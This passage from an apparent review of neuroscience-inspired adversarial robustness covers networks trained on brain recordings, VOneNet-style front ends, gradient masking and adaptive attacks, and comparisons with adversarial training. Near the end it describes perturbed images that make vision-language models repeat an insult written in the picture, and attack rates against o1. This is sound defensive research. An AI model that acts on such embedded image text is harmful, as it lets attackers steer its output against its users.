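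The V1 similarities resembled the pixel similarities, which makes sense because two photographs with similar pixels will activate many of the same V1 neurons. The main difference was that the V1 similarities covered a wider range of values. Training directly on the pixel similarities helped somewhat against random noise and one type of attack, but not against adversarial examples made for another network.

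Attias's team then exaggerated the contrast in the table with a threshold, usually 0.8:

$$S^{\text{target}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } |S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}| \le 0.8 \\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} < -0.8 \end{cases}$$

A pair of photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.9 gets a target of 1, and a pair at 0.5 gets 0. (In practice the targets stop just short of 1 and −1, where the arctanh in Li's loss is infinite.) The network learns to represent near-identical photographs identically and to treat almost all other pairs as unrelated. Attias's team suggests that the network treats very similar photographs as slightly altered copies of each other. That would plausibly make it ignore small changes.

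A ResNet-18 trained with the pixel table was about as robust as one trained on the mouse data against random noise, adversarial examples made for another network, and the boundary attack, which starts from a picture that already fools the network and moves it closer to the original. The pictures used for the table could come from CIFAR-10 itself, and as few as 100 of them gave a meaningful gain. Neither the pixel table nor the mouse table helped against SimBA, an attack that tries one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

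So Li's gains do not depend on anything specific to mice, at least under these attacks. All of them were black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the network but cannot see its weights. The two tables might differ under white-box PGD, which the comparison leaves out. The result also covers only V1, the area closest to the raw image. Pixel similarity is unlikely to approximate later areas nearly as well, since they group pictures by object. Later areas gave the largest gains in the fMRI experiment, but Shao's team did not test a pixel-based table there.

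### Coarse and fine detail

Attias's team also found that their regularized networks relied more on coarse structure than ordinary ones did, and earlier work had found the same for networks trained on neural data. This supports the idea that recordings improve robustness by making networks rely more on coarse features.

To test it, researchers need a way to measure coarseness. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Low frequencies give the broad layout of light and dark, and high frequencies give fine texture. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. People depend on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image. Ajay Subramanian and colleagues reported in 2023 that noise in this band badly disrupts people's object recognition,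 while noise elsewhere has little effect.

In their 2026 follow-up, Shao and colleagues inferred which frequencies a network relies on from the attacks that fooled it, since an attacker limited to small changes does best by targeting whatever the network is most sensitive to. Robustness correlated with reliance on the middle band (0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and correlated negatively with reliance on the finest band, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81).

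The team used phase scrambling to produce the same preferences without brain data. An image can be broken into striped patterns of different frequencies, each with a strength and a position. Shifting the positions at random makes the objects unrecognizable but leaves the strengths unchanged. The team scrambled every frequency outside a chosen band, so only that band was useful for naming the object.

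One version kept the middle band and one kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more kept the frequencies that survive blurring, which include part of the middle band. The last two were included because earlier studies had used blurred pictures to argue for coarse features, and the middle band might have caused the gains they reported.

Besides finding that neither preference brought more than a slight gain, the team ran several further tests:

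- They trained networks on a mixture of pictures that kept the middle band and pictures that kept the coarsest one. These networks came closest to the guided networks' pattern of frequency use, but they were less robust than ordinary networks.
- They scrambled only the middle band and left everything else intact. Robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled only the coarsest band, so the middle band is not especially necessary either.
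- They filtered frequencies out of the training pictures instead of scrambling them. This brought no gain, even when it favoured coarse features.
- They compared each network's similarities with those from human fMRI in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the networks were about as similar to the brain as an ordinary one. The strongest blur-based version was modestly more similar to V1 and V4, but still far below the guided networks.

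These results, and the small gains in robustness from even large shifts toward coarse features, are hard to reconcile with the coarse-feature explanation, at least for the fMRI gains. Shao's team thinks the frequencies show where in the picture the useful information lies, and that a network can use those frequencies without learning what the brain extracts from them.

The team acknowledges a weakness in the test. Altering the training pictures shifts a whole network's preferences at once, whereas neurons in visual cortex are tuned to many different scales even within a small area. Building a preference into the network's design might work better. Li's group had reported better robustness from a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network, but such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker follows, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

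The pixel-table networks, which also favoured coarse features, matched the mouse-trained ones, but the gains there were smaller and the attacks weaker. A preference for coarse features could still account for much of the robustness to noise that V1 data provide.

### Are robust networks more like brains?

If brain-like representations make a network robust, then networks made robust in other ways might also be more brain-like. Several findings suggest that they are. Adversarially trained networks are useful for designing images that change people's judgments or the activity of neurons in monkeys, and a 2026 experiment found that images designed with them control neurons better than images designed with ordinary networks. In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues made images that a robust classifier and an ordinary one labelled differently, and people's labels tended to match the robust classifier's.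 Matching a network to the brain also seems to make its behaviour more human-like. MIT News reported that the network Joel Dapello's team trained on recordings from monkey IT tended to succeed on the pictures that people get right and fail on those that people get wrong.

The most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026). Researchers often use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to work out from fMRI what a person is looking at. They train a decoder to predict CLIP's representation of the picture from brain activity, then look for the photograph whose representation is closest to the prediction. Bok's team kept the decoder the same and replaced CLIP with four adversarially trained versions of it. With the best version, the method found the right photograph 13% more often, in relative terms, than with the original CLIP.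 The robust versions also had higher representational similarity to the fMRI data, a comparison that does not involve the decoder.

Other measures give different results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a narrower test, which compares only the parts of a representation that help to tell objects apart. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers find the weighted sum of responses that best separates them. This sum gives each picture a score for how strongly it looks like one or the other. They calculate the scores for a monkey and for a network, then correlate the two sets, correcting for noise. A high correlation means that the same cars look plane-like to both.

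The data came from about 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques, which saw 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The two monkeys' data correlated at 0.57. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.69, so adversarial training seems to lead networks to a common solution that is no closer to the monkeys'. Two animals and at most a few hundred neurons are a small basis for a general claim, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.27 is large.

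Reznik's experiment with people supports the same conclusion. His team designed the images to make four robust classifiers disagree, and also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. On average, these 17 agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often. A human-like classifier could have done well on these images, because when the team simulated viewers who chose as one of the original four classifiers would, that classifier predicted their choices with 85.5% to 87.9% accuracy.

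The positive and negative findings are compatible. Adversarial training makes a classifier's answer stable within a small distance of each training photograph, but it has little direct effect on where the boundary between two categories falls further away. A network can therefore share enough of the brain's sensitivities to help decode fMRI and still draw its categories differently. Robustness also doesn't prove that a network has brain-like representations. When a network trained on brain data becomes more robust, researchers have to check separately whether it became more brain-like and whether that caused the gain in robustness.

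### The experiment that is still missing

For V1, the controls leave little need for a brain-specific explanation. Pixels can replace the mouse recordings, shuffled monkey data give nearly the same accuracy as real data, and the evidence that real monkey data help more under attack comes from a single-step test. For later areas such as TO, the untrained predictor is evidence against the idea that any penalty would work, and the scrambled training pictures are evidence against a simple preference for coarse features. Of the three explanations, that leaves a brain-specific cause, but the recordings may instead supply general information about what the photographs show, which researchers could get more easily elsewhere.

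Shao and colleagues report that training a network on only the coarse geometry of the human representations is enough to broadly reproduce the robustness benefit. If that geometry mostly reflects which pictures show similar kinds of things, object labels or captions might supply it too.

Researchers could test this by repeating the fMRI experiment with a predictor trained on something other than brain activity. It would use the same 8,859 photographs as the brain predictor, but learn to predict their captions, the objects they contain or another network's responses to them. The researchers would add noise to these targets until the predictor was only as accurate as the one for TO, because a cleaner signal might help regardless of its source. They would also degrade the TO data to V1's quality, to show whether TO's lead over V1 comes from the area or from its better signal. They would then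 test all the networks against PGD and AutoAttack at the standard budget of 4/255.

Li's VGG comparison is the closest existing test, but it used early-layer features and random noise. If non-brain targets worked as well as TO data, the recordings would be unnecessary. If the TO data worked better, the result would still depend on which substitutes were tested, because Safarani's simulation showed that a robust artificial network can also pass on its robustness. The strongest test would therefore include a robust network among the substitutes.

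## Does a first layer built like the visual cortex protect a network?

Researchers can build what neuroscientists know about the visual cortex into a network's first layer, instead of training the network to match recordings. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this in 2020 with VOneNet. They replaced the first block of a standard classifier with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), called the VOneBlock, and trained everything after it on labelled photographs. They used monkey data to set the properties of the model neurons before training, so other teams can put the same block in front of other networks without collecting new recordings.

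### How VOneNet works

Neuroscientists describe the edge or stripes that a V1 neuron prefers with a Gabor filter, a set of stripes that fades away from the centre of a small patch of the visual field:

$$G_\phi(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos\left(2\pi f x' + \phi\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position in the patch, and $x'$ and $y'$ give the same position after rotating the axes by the neuron's preferred angle. The frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the pattern extends across and along the stripes. The model specifies size in cycles, as $n_x = \sigma_x f$.

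In the ImageNet version, a photograph 224 pixels wide covers 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. A neuron with $f = 2$ prefers cycles 14 pixels wide, and if $n_x = 0.5$, its $\sigma_x$ is a quarter of a degree, or 7 pixels. The team drew the properties of 512 filters at random from distributions that neurophysiologists had measured in macaques, and training does not change them. The preferred frequencies run from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, or 4 to 45 cycles across the picture. No filter is tuned to the finest band, from 56 to 112 cycles, which fragile networks relied on most in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

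Half of the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, the two main types of neuron in V1. Both start by multiplying the filter by the image patch $I$ and adding up the result:

$$R_\phi = \sum_{x,y} G_\phi(x,y)\, I(x,y), \qquad S = \max(0, R_\phi), \qquad C = \sqrt{R_\phi^2 + R_{\phi+90^\circ}^2}$$

A simple cell's response $S$ is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A complex cell's response $C$ combines the sums from two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Suppose a grating in the photograph lines up with the first filter, so the two sums are 1 and 0. If the grating moves sideways by a quarter of a cycle, 3.5 pixels in the example above, the sums become 0 and 1. The simple cell's response drops to 0, but the complex cell's response stays at 1 (before the model multiplies it by a constant), so the complex cell tolerates small shifts in position.

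The last step adds noise. A monkey's V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the animal sees the same picture, and the variance of this count is about equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The VOneBlock converts each response $z$ into the number of spikes a real neuron would be expected to fire in 25 milliseconds, adds random noise with that variance, and converts the result back:

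$$\tilde z = z + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal{N}(0,\; a z + b)$$

With the default values, $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.07$, a response of 1 corresponds to 0.42 spikes and receives noise with a standard deviation of 1.85. Even a silent unit receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.76. This makes single units very unreliable, so the trained layers have to combine many of them.

### Large gains at tiny budgets

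The roadmap lists a gain of 37.1 points for a ResNet-50 with this front end under strong PGD attacks, compared with at most 20.9 for any network trained on recordings. The size of the gain depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained the design with small changes and attacked it with 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Marques also worked on the original, so the test is not independent, but it gives results for each budget. The table's last column shows EVNet, which adds a model of the retina and thalamus in front of V1.

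| Largest change to each colour value | ResNet-50 | With V1 front end | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A gain of 37 points is in line with the gains of 39 and 30 points that the V1 front end produced at the two smallest attack budgets. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, it added one point, and the network classified about one photograph in 80 correctly. At the smallest budget, saving the altered image in an ordinary file would round away the attacker's changes.

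The front end also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, by 2.5 points in this version and 3.7 in the original, which scored 71.7%. On pictures with ordinary distortions, it raised average accuracy only slightly, from 38.8% to 40.4%. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose by almost seven points, but accuracy on pictures with simulated weather fell by 3.5. Training on artificially varied pictures helps much more. A plain ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a method of this kind, scored 52.6% on the distorted pictures, and adding the V1 front end raised this only to 53.4%.

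### Why the noise protects the network

VOneNet's protection depends heavily on its noise, but noise isn't enough without suitable filters. When the VOneNet team added similar noise to the output of an ordinary learned first layer, the noise gave less protection than it did in VOneNet.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied how the noise works in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. Showing the network one photograph many times produces a cloud of slightly different representations at the output of the V1 layer. Attacked copies of the photograph produce a second cloud. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart. When the attack was weak, the clouds largely overlapped and the classifier often failed. The later layers likewise receive little that distinguishes the attacked copies from the original. As the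 attack grew stronger, the clouds separated and the network's accuracy fell.

This explains why the table shows strong protection at tiny budgets and almost none at standard ones. More noise would hide larger changes, but it would also make pictures of different objects harder to tell apart. In a CIFAR-10 model, Dapello and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Adversarial training seems to work differently. It keeps the region around each picture about the same size from layer to layer, whereas in VOneNet that region expands, as it does in an undefended network.

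The same paper reports a similar effect in hearing. The researchers trained networks to recognise 793 spoken words from a model of the ear's response and added noise to that response. Networks were most robust with an intermediate amount of noise, though slightly less robust than with adversarial training. Training with noise also made networks more robust when the noise was switched off during the attack, as the VOneNet team had found for images. The noise therefore affects what the later layers learn, as well as hiding small changes to the input at test time.

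### Testing a noisy or fixed front end fairly

Noise can also mask gradients, so a fair test of VOneNet averages the gradient over several runs at every step of PGD:

$$\nabla f \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla f_i$$

The gradient from a single run partly follows directions that only work for that run's noise. Averaging the gradient over $k = 10$ runs shrinks this random part by a factor of about three and keeps the part that would fool the network on most runs. Athalye and colleagues recommended this method for attacking randomised defences.

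Averaging can reverse a result. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes tests of noise inserted into a ResNet-50 and into DeiT-S, a vision transformer. A vision transformer is an image model that splits a picture into patches and combines information across them. With noise, both networks looked more robust than their noise-free versions under ordinary PGD, but they were less robust under PGD with averaging.

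VOneNet does better on this test. Piper and colleagues averaged over 10 runs, as in earlier work on VOneNets, and found on 500 pictures that averaging over as many as 64 barely strengthened the attack. Adding steps stopped helping the attack after about 32, and accuracy fell to zero at large budgets, as it should when the attack works properly. VOneNet also kept some benefit when the noise was off during the attack. So the protection against tiny changes is probably real, though all of these checks rely on PGD.

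Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found that gradient attacks can fail even when a front end contains no noise or rounding. They froze a trained classifier and put a small image-denoising network in front of it, with no biology in its design. They trained the denoiser on adversarial examples, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The combined model stayed accurate on clean pictures, and a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points. An attack that worked around the front end's misleading gradient succeeded almost every time. The training method produced this effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both vision transformers and older networks.

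Black-box attacks partly exposed the problem. Boytsov and colleagues hid it again by choosing one of three such models at random for every query. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, this random ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about 15 points above the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey. It scored 18.2% under an attack designed for this defence. AutoAttack's version for randomised models uses only gradient attacks, so a front end that masks gradients can defeat it too.

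*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a front end that imitates the direct electrical links between neighbouring cells in the retina, and reports that it helps defend the network behind it. The advantage disappears if training gradients can pass through the front end. The paper's explanation is that such gradients give an attacker an opening, and it compares blocking them to the lack of connections from the cortex back to the retina. A less favourable explanation is that the front end protects the network mainly by blocking the gradient that the attack needs. An attack that replaces the blocked step with a smooth approximation could distinguish the two explanations.

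### An independent re-test

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the VOneBlock in front of a small three-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD at a standard perturbation size of 8/255, averaging each gradient over 10 runs. They also replaced the VOneBlock's parts one at a time.

| First layer | Noise | Clean pictures | Under PGD at 8/255 |
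|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | Poisson-like | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 filters | None | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| V1 filters | Equal for every unit, standard deviation 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters | Poisson-like | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Wavelet filters | Equal for every unit, standard deviation 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelet filters | None | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% |

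The V1 front end made the network only slightly robust, with accuracy under attack about the same as random guessing among ten categories. Neither the filters nor the noise provided any robustness alone. The VOneNet team had found its network comparable to an adversarially trained one, which Su and Kempe attribute to the team's use of attacks at a sixteenth of the standard strength. Su and Kempe's test may have put the VOneBlock at a disadvantage, because their classifier was very small and the VOneBlock was designed for much larger photographs. But the ImageNet results at an attack strength of 4/255 are no better.

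A noisy front end can easily make a network look more robust than it is. Under AutoAttack, the V1 model scored 27.6%, three times its score under PGD and slightly above the adversarially trained network's 26.2%. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test, so it evidently missed many adversarial examples that PGD had found. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower PGD score is the one to trust.

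Su and Kempe conclude that the noise must be Poisson-like to protect a network, because equal noise for every unit gave no protection. But Dapello and colleagues found that equal noise worked about as well as Poisson-like noise on ImageNet when they matched its overall size. The difference in the amount of noise probably explains the disagreement. Su and Kempe's equal noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, less than half of what the Poisson-like version adds even to a silent unit.

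The wavelet result is harder to reconcile with the brain-based explanation. A wavelet is a small wave-like pattern that fades at its edges, much like a Gabor filter. Su and Kempe used a standard transform that applies wavelets at several scales, discards the sign of the result, averages it over small regions and repeats the process. The transform uses no monkey data, and they tuned only the amount of noise. It kept more than twice as much accuracy under attack as the V1 front end and lost about two points on clean pictures. A first layer of fixed, striped filters with added noise can therefore be useful even if the filters don't come from measurements of a monkey.

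### Does it help to copy V1 more closely?

Several teams have tried to improve VOneNet by making it more like the brain. The best argument for copying the details comes from *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), which compared two front ends that covered the same range of filter properties. One drew the properties from the macaque measurements, and the other evenly from the whole range. Both used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with the noise switched off.

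Across 15 kinds of distortion, the network with monkey-like properties averaged 23.9% accuracy, the one with evenly spread properties 21.8%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 22.1%. The even version had many small filters tuned to fine stripes, which are rare among monkey neurons. These filters responded strongly and dominated the later layers. The distribution of properties therefore matters for distortions, but only by about two points, and "necessary" is a strong word for a comparison of two distributions. Barbulescu and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks. In Su and Kempe's tests, the wavelets, which used no monkey measurements, did better against such attacks.

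The best filters also seem to depend on the threat. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the filters tuned to high frequencies made VOneNet easier to attack but better at recognising blurred pictures. This is further evidence that a simple preference for coarse features does not explain robustness to attacks. In 2021 Avinash Baidya and colleagues made use of the trade-off by combining several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of distortion, into one ensemble. This may be a sensible way to build a classifier, but it is less like the brain, which has only one V1.

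In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) placed a model of the retina, and of the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to V1, before the V1 stage. The new stage adjusts for overall brightness, applies filters that compare the centre of a spot with its surroundings, then adjusts part of the result for local contrast. With both stages, a ResNet-18 averaged about 26% accuracy on distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures, up from 22%, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. These networks had no noise, and the team did not test them against adversarial attacks.

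The 2025 version, listed as EVNet in the ImageNet table, has noise in both stages. To find out what each part contributes, Piper and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and retrained the network. The attack figures below are averages over six weak attacks, including those at 1/1020 and 1/255.

| Version | Clean pictures | Distorted pictures | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 39.1% | 16.4% |
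| V1 front end only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Full EVNet | 70.5% | 41.9% | 53.8% |
| EVNet without its V1 stage | 71.6% | 42.7% | 51.8% |
| EVNet without noise in the early stage | 72.6% | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| EVNet without contrast adjustment | 70.7% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| EVNet without the colour pathway | 60.7% | 34.9% | 46.7% |

Removing the V1 stage lowered the network's score under attack by two points and slightly improved the other two scores. The network needs one biologically inspired stage with noise, but whether that stage imitates V1 or the retina apparently matters little. Removing the early noise lowered the score under attack by more than five points, even though the team increased the V1 noise to compensate. Removing the colour pathway lowered it the most, but also made the network much worse at recognising clean pictures.

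The contrast adjustment made the network more like V1 but hardly changed its robustness. With it, the model neurons behaved more like real ones, especially in how they respond to what lies outside their own patch of the picture. Without it, the network's score for V1-like properties fell from 0.826 to 0.768. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, found something similar when they added several V1-like components to a network. Only one, a tuned form of normalisation, improved average accuracy on distorted pictures, by half a percentage point from a baseline of 27.8%. Mohammed (2025), by contrast, reports better resistance to attacks from a network that adjusts each response to its surroundings. This may be because Mohammed's model computes the adjustment from the picture instead of using a fixed set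 of filters.

### Newer kinds of network

VOneNet and EVNet were built for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and Piper and colleagues present EVNet as an alternative to vision transformers. Among convolutional networks, EVNet's front end lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.0 points with a ResNet-50, 6.7 with the more specialised EfficientNet-B0, and 8.5 with the small CORnet-Z. A network tuned closely to ordinary photographs may adapt less well to an altered input.

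A transformer could respond differently again, since its first layer does little more than cut the picture into patches. The transformer results above came from plain noise and a plain denoiser, and in both cases the apparent robustness disappeared under a better attack. To show that a cortex-like front end protects a transformer, researchers would need to test it at 4/255 with averaged gradients and an attack designed for that front end, and compare it with a wavelet layer that has the same amount of noise.

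## How do brain-derived defences compare with adversarial training, and how robust are brains?

Researchers have nearly always compared brain-derived networks with undefended ones, although Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, think a comparison with robust networks would matter more for safety. The table uses published figures to make that comparison for ImageNet, showing accuracy on clean photographs and under PGD attack at the standard budget of 4/255.

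| Network | Defence | Clean pictures | Under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | V1 front end | 72.9% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-101 | Adversarial training | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | Adversarial training | 74.7% | 52.2% |
| Swin-L, a larger transformer | Adversarial training | 79.7% | 63.9% |

The first two rows come from Piper's tests of the V1 front end. Reznik and his colleagues tested the other three networks with 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 photographs. The networks differ in size and training, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the 45-point gap between the two ResNets is too large for those differences to explain. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 is only about two points less accurate on clean photographs than the network with the V1 front end.

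Most tests of networks trained on brain recordings used perturbations too small to include in this table. Dapello's team, for example, used ε = 0.001, about a sixteenth of 4/255. Li's network, which was trained on mouse recordings, was much easier to fool than an adversarially trained one.

Researchers track the best defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Bunzel lists its leaders as of July 2026. The best ImageNet network correctly classifies 62.12% of images under attack and 78.80% of clean photographs. The best robust accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100.

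All three records use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a step to networks that have already gone through adversarial training. The step suppresses small variations of each feature around its average value. These variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy, but attackers exploit them. The step raised the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

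Adversarial training has drawbacks. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean photographs than unprotected networks of the same design. Each training step also takes about nine times as long with the usual ten-step attack on every picture. And the training protects mainly against the kind of change it used. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50s cope with altered structure in pictures but not with altered colours. Brain data could therefore still be useful if it improved networks that already have adversarial training.

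### Can copying a robust system add to adversarial training?

Mineault and colleagues studied this in simulations where a robust network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. Safarani's team had used a similar substitute for a monkey, but their teacher had learned to handle distorted pictures, while Mineault's had to withstand an attacker. Mineault's team also compared the copying method directly with adversarial training.

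The first task was MNIST-1D, a set of simple digit-like signals that a program can generate in any quantity. The team adversarially trained a small network with three convolutional layers on a large amount of this data. They then used this network as a teacher and trained student networks to give the same labels. Some students also had to match the teacher's representational similarities at all three layers on clean examples only, much as Li's classifier had to match the mouse similarities.

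With the smallest training set and an attack budget of ε = 0.16, students trained on labels alone reached 45% accuracy under attack. Students that also matched the teacher's representations reached 62%, and students that were themselves adversarially trained reached 68%. Matching the teacher therefore produced 17 of the 23 points gained from adversarial training, without training the student on any adversarial examples.

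When the team combined the two methods, matching consistently improved on adversarial training alone, but by at most one point. According to the roadmap, published scaling laws suggest that a developer could gain the same point by roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training. That estimate is rough and applies to CIFAR-10, a toy task. A one-point gain could be worth having if brain data were cheap, since doubling the compute for a large network is expensive.

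On CIFAR-10, matching a robust teacher helped again, but the gain shrank and eventually disappeared as the team added more noise to the teacher's activity. This is a serious problem for real recordings, which are noisy. The simulation supports the use of a predictor by Li's team, who gained much more from its noise-free output than from raw recordings. It is unclear how the simulated noise levels compare with those of a particular electrode array or scanner.

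The simulated teacher also had other advantages over any brain as a source of data. The team could observe its layers completely, whereas Dapello's monkey data covered 188 of the many millions of neurons in IT. The teacher had the same kind of layers as the student, so each student layer had an obvious counterpart to match. The team had already made the teacher robust to attack through adversarial training, whereas real neurons may or may not be robust.

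Mineault and colleagues conclude that the path to making networks more robust by using brain data directly is rather narrow. They are more hopeful that a better understanding of the brain could inspire new algorithms.

### How far can adversarial training go?

Progress with adversarial training is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough computing power. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they produced the rest with image generators of varying quality.

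They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic data, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $A$, $B$, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains as a floor. The fitted $E$ is larger for poorer generators, so better pictures lower this floor as well as speeding up progress.

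According to the formula, the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same training compute, Bartoldson's team trained a network of 79 million weights that scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the old record. Using more compute, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the team then set a new record of 73.71%.

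The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record-setting network. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained, and it covers one family of networks on tiny pictures. Still, it suggests that progress needs better methods. Candidates include brain-inspired methods, better image generators, more efficient algorithms and new network designs.

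RobustBench has changed little since then. MeanSparse added 1.57 points to the score of Bartoldson's network, and Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. This doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because researchers can lose interest in a leaderboard and continue their work elsewhere.

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attacks succeeded 3.2% less often on average with ten times as much training data, and 13.4% less often with a model ten times as large. But these attacks were mostly random noise, masks, common distortions and changes of style. None used the network's gradient, so the result is only weak evidence about the worst case that Bartoldson's team measured.

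Another defence is to have models reason for longer before answering. Researchers at OpenAI found that this made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less against image attacks. On a set of images made to fool Google's Bard chatbot, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time, falling to 39% at the most reasoning the team tried.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suspected that a model can't reason its way out of an attack if its vision has already failed. They tested three related models that answer questions about images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered each image by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat an insult written in the picture. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the image made the attack much harder against the most robust model but did not clearly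 protect the other two, and the attack on the unprotected model succeeded.

McDonald's team then gave a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, a robust image encoder. Longer reasoning significantly improved this version's resistance to attacked images, whereas it had barely helped the original. In one example, the robust version identified a weevil after mentioning its snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original's reasoning described the snout as absent and its answer was wrong. Reasoning therefore seems to build on adversarial training rather than replace it. Proponents of brain data as an alternative starting point would need to show a comparable effect.

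### How robust are a monkey's neurons?

The case for copying brains assumes that they are more robust than the best networks, but neuroscientists had little direct evidence for this. Nobody has all of a brain's weights, so researchers cannot follow its gradient to find adversarial images, and random changes to a picture are a poor substitute.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) got around this by attacking a model of the neurons and then showing the resulting pictures to a monkey with electrodes in IT. (Chong Guo's team is separate from the one that ran the EEG experiment.) The model started as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an extra layer that predicted activity at 21 recording sites. For each site, the team used PGD to find the small change to a photograph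 that the model predicted would alter the site's firing most.

The researchers showed the monkey each original and altered photograph at least twice, for a tenth of a second each time, and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each appearance. They then retrained the model on the responses and designed better attacks for the next day. After six days, the smallest attacks changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as on the second day.

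To compare neurons with network units, the team defined the sensitivity of site $i$ as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

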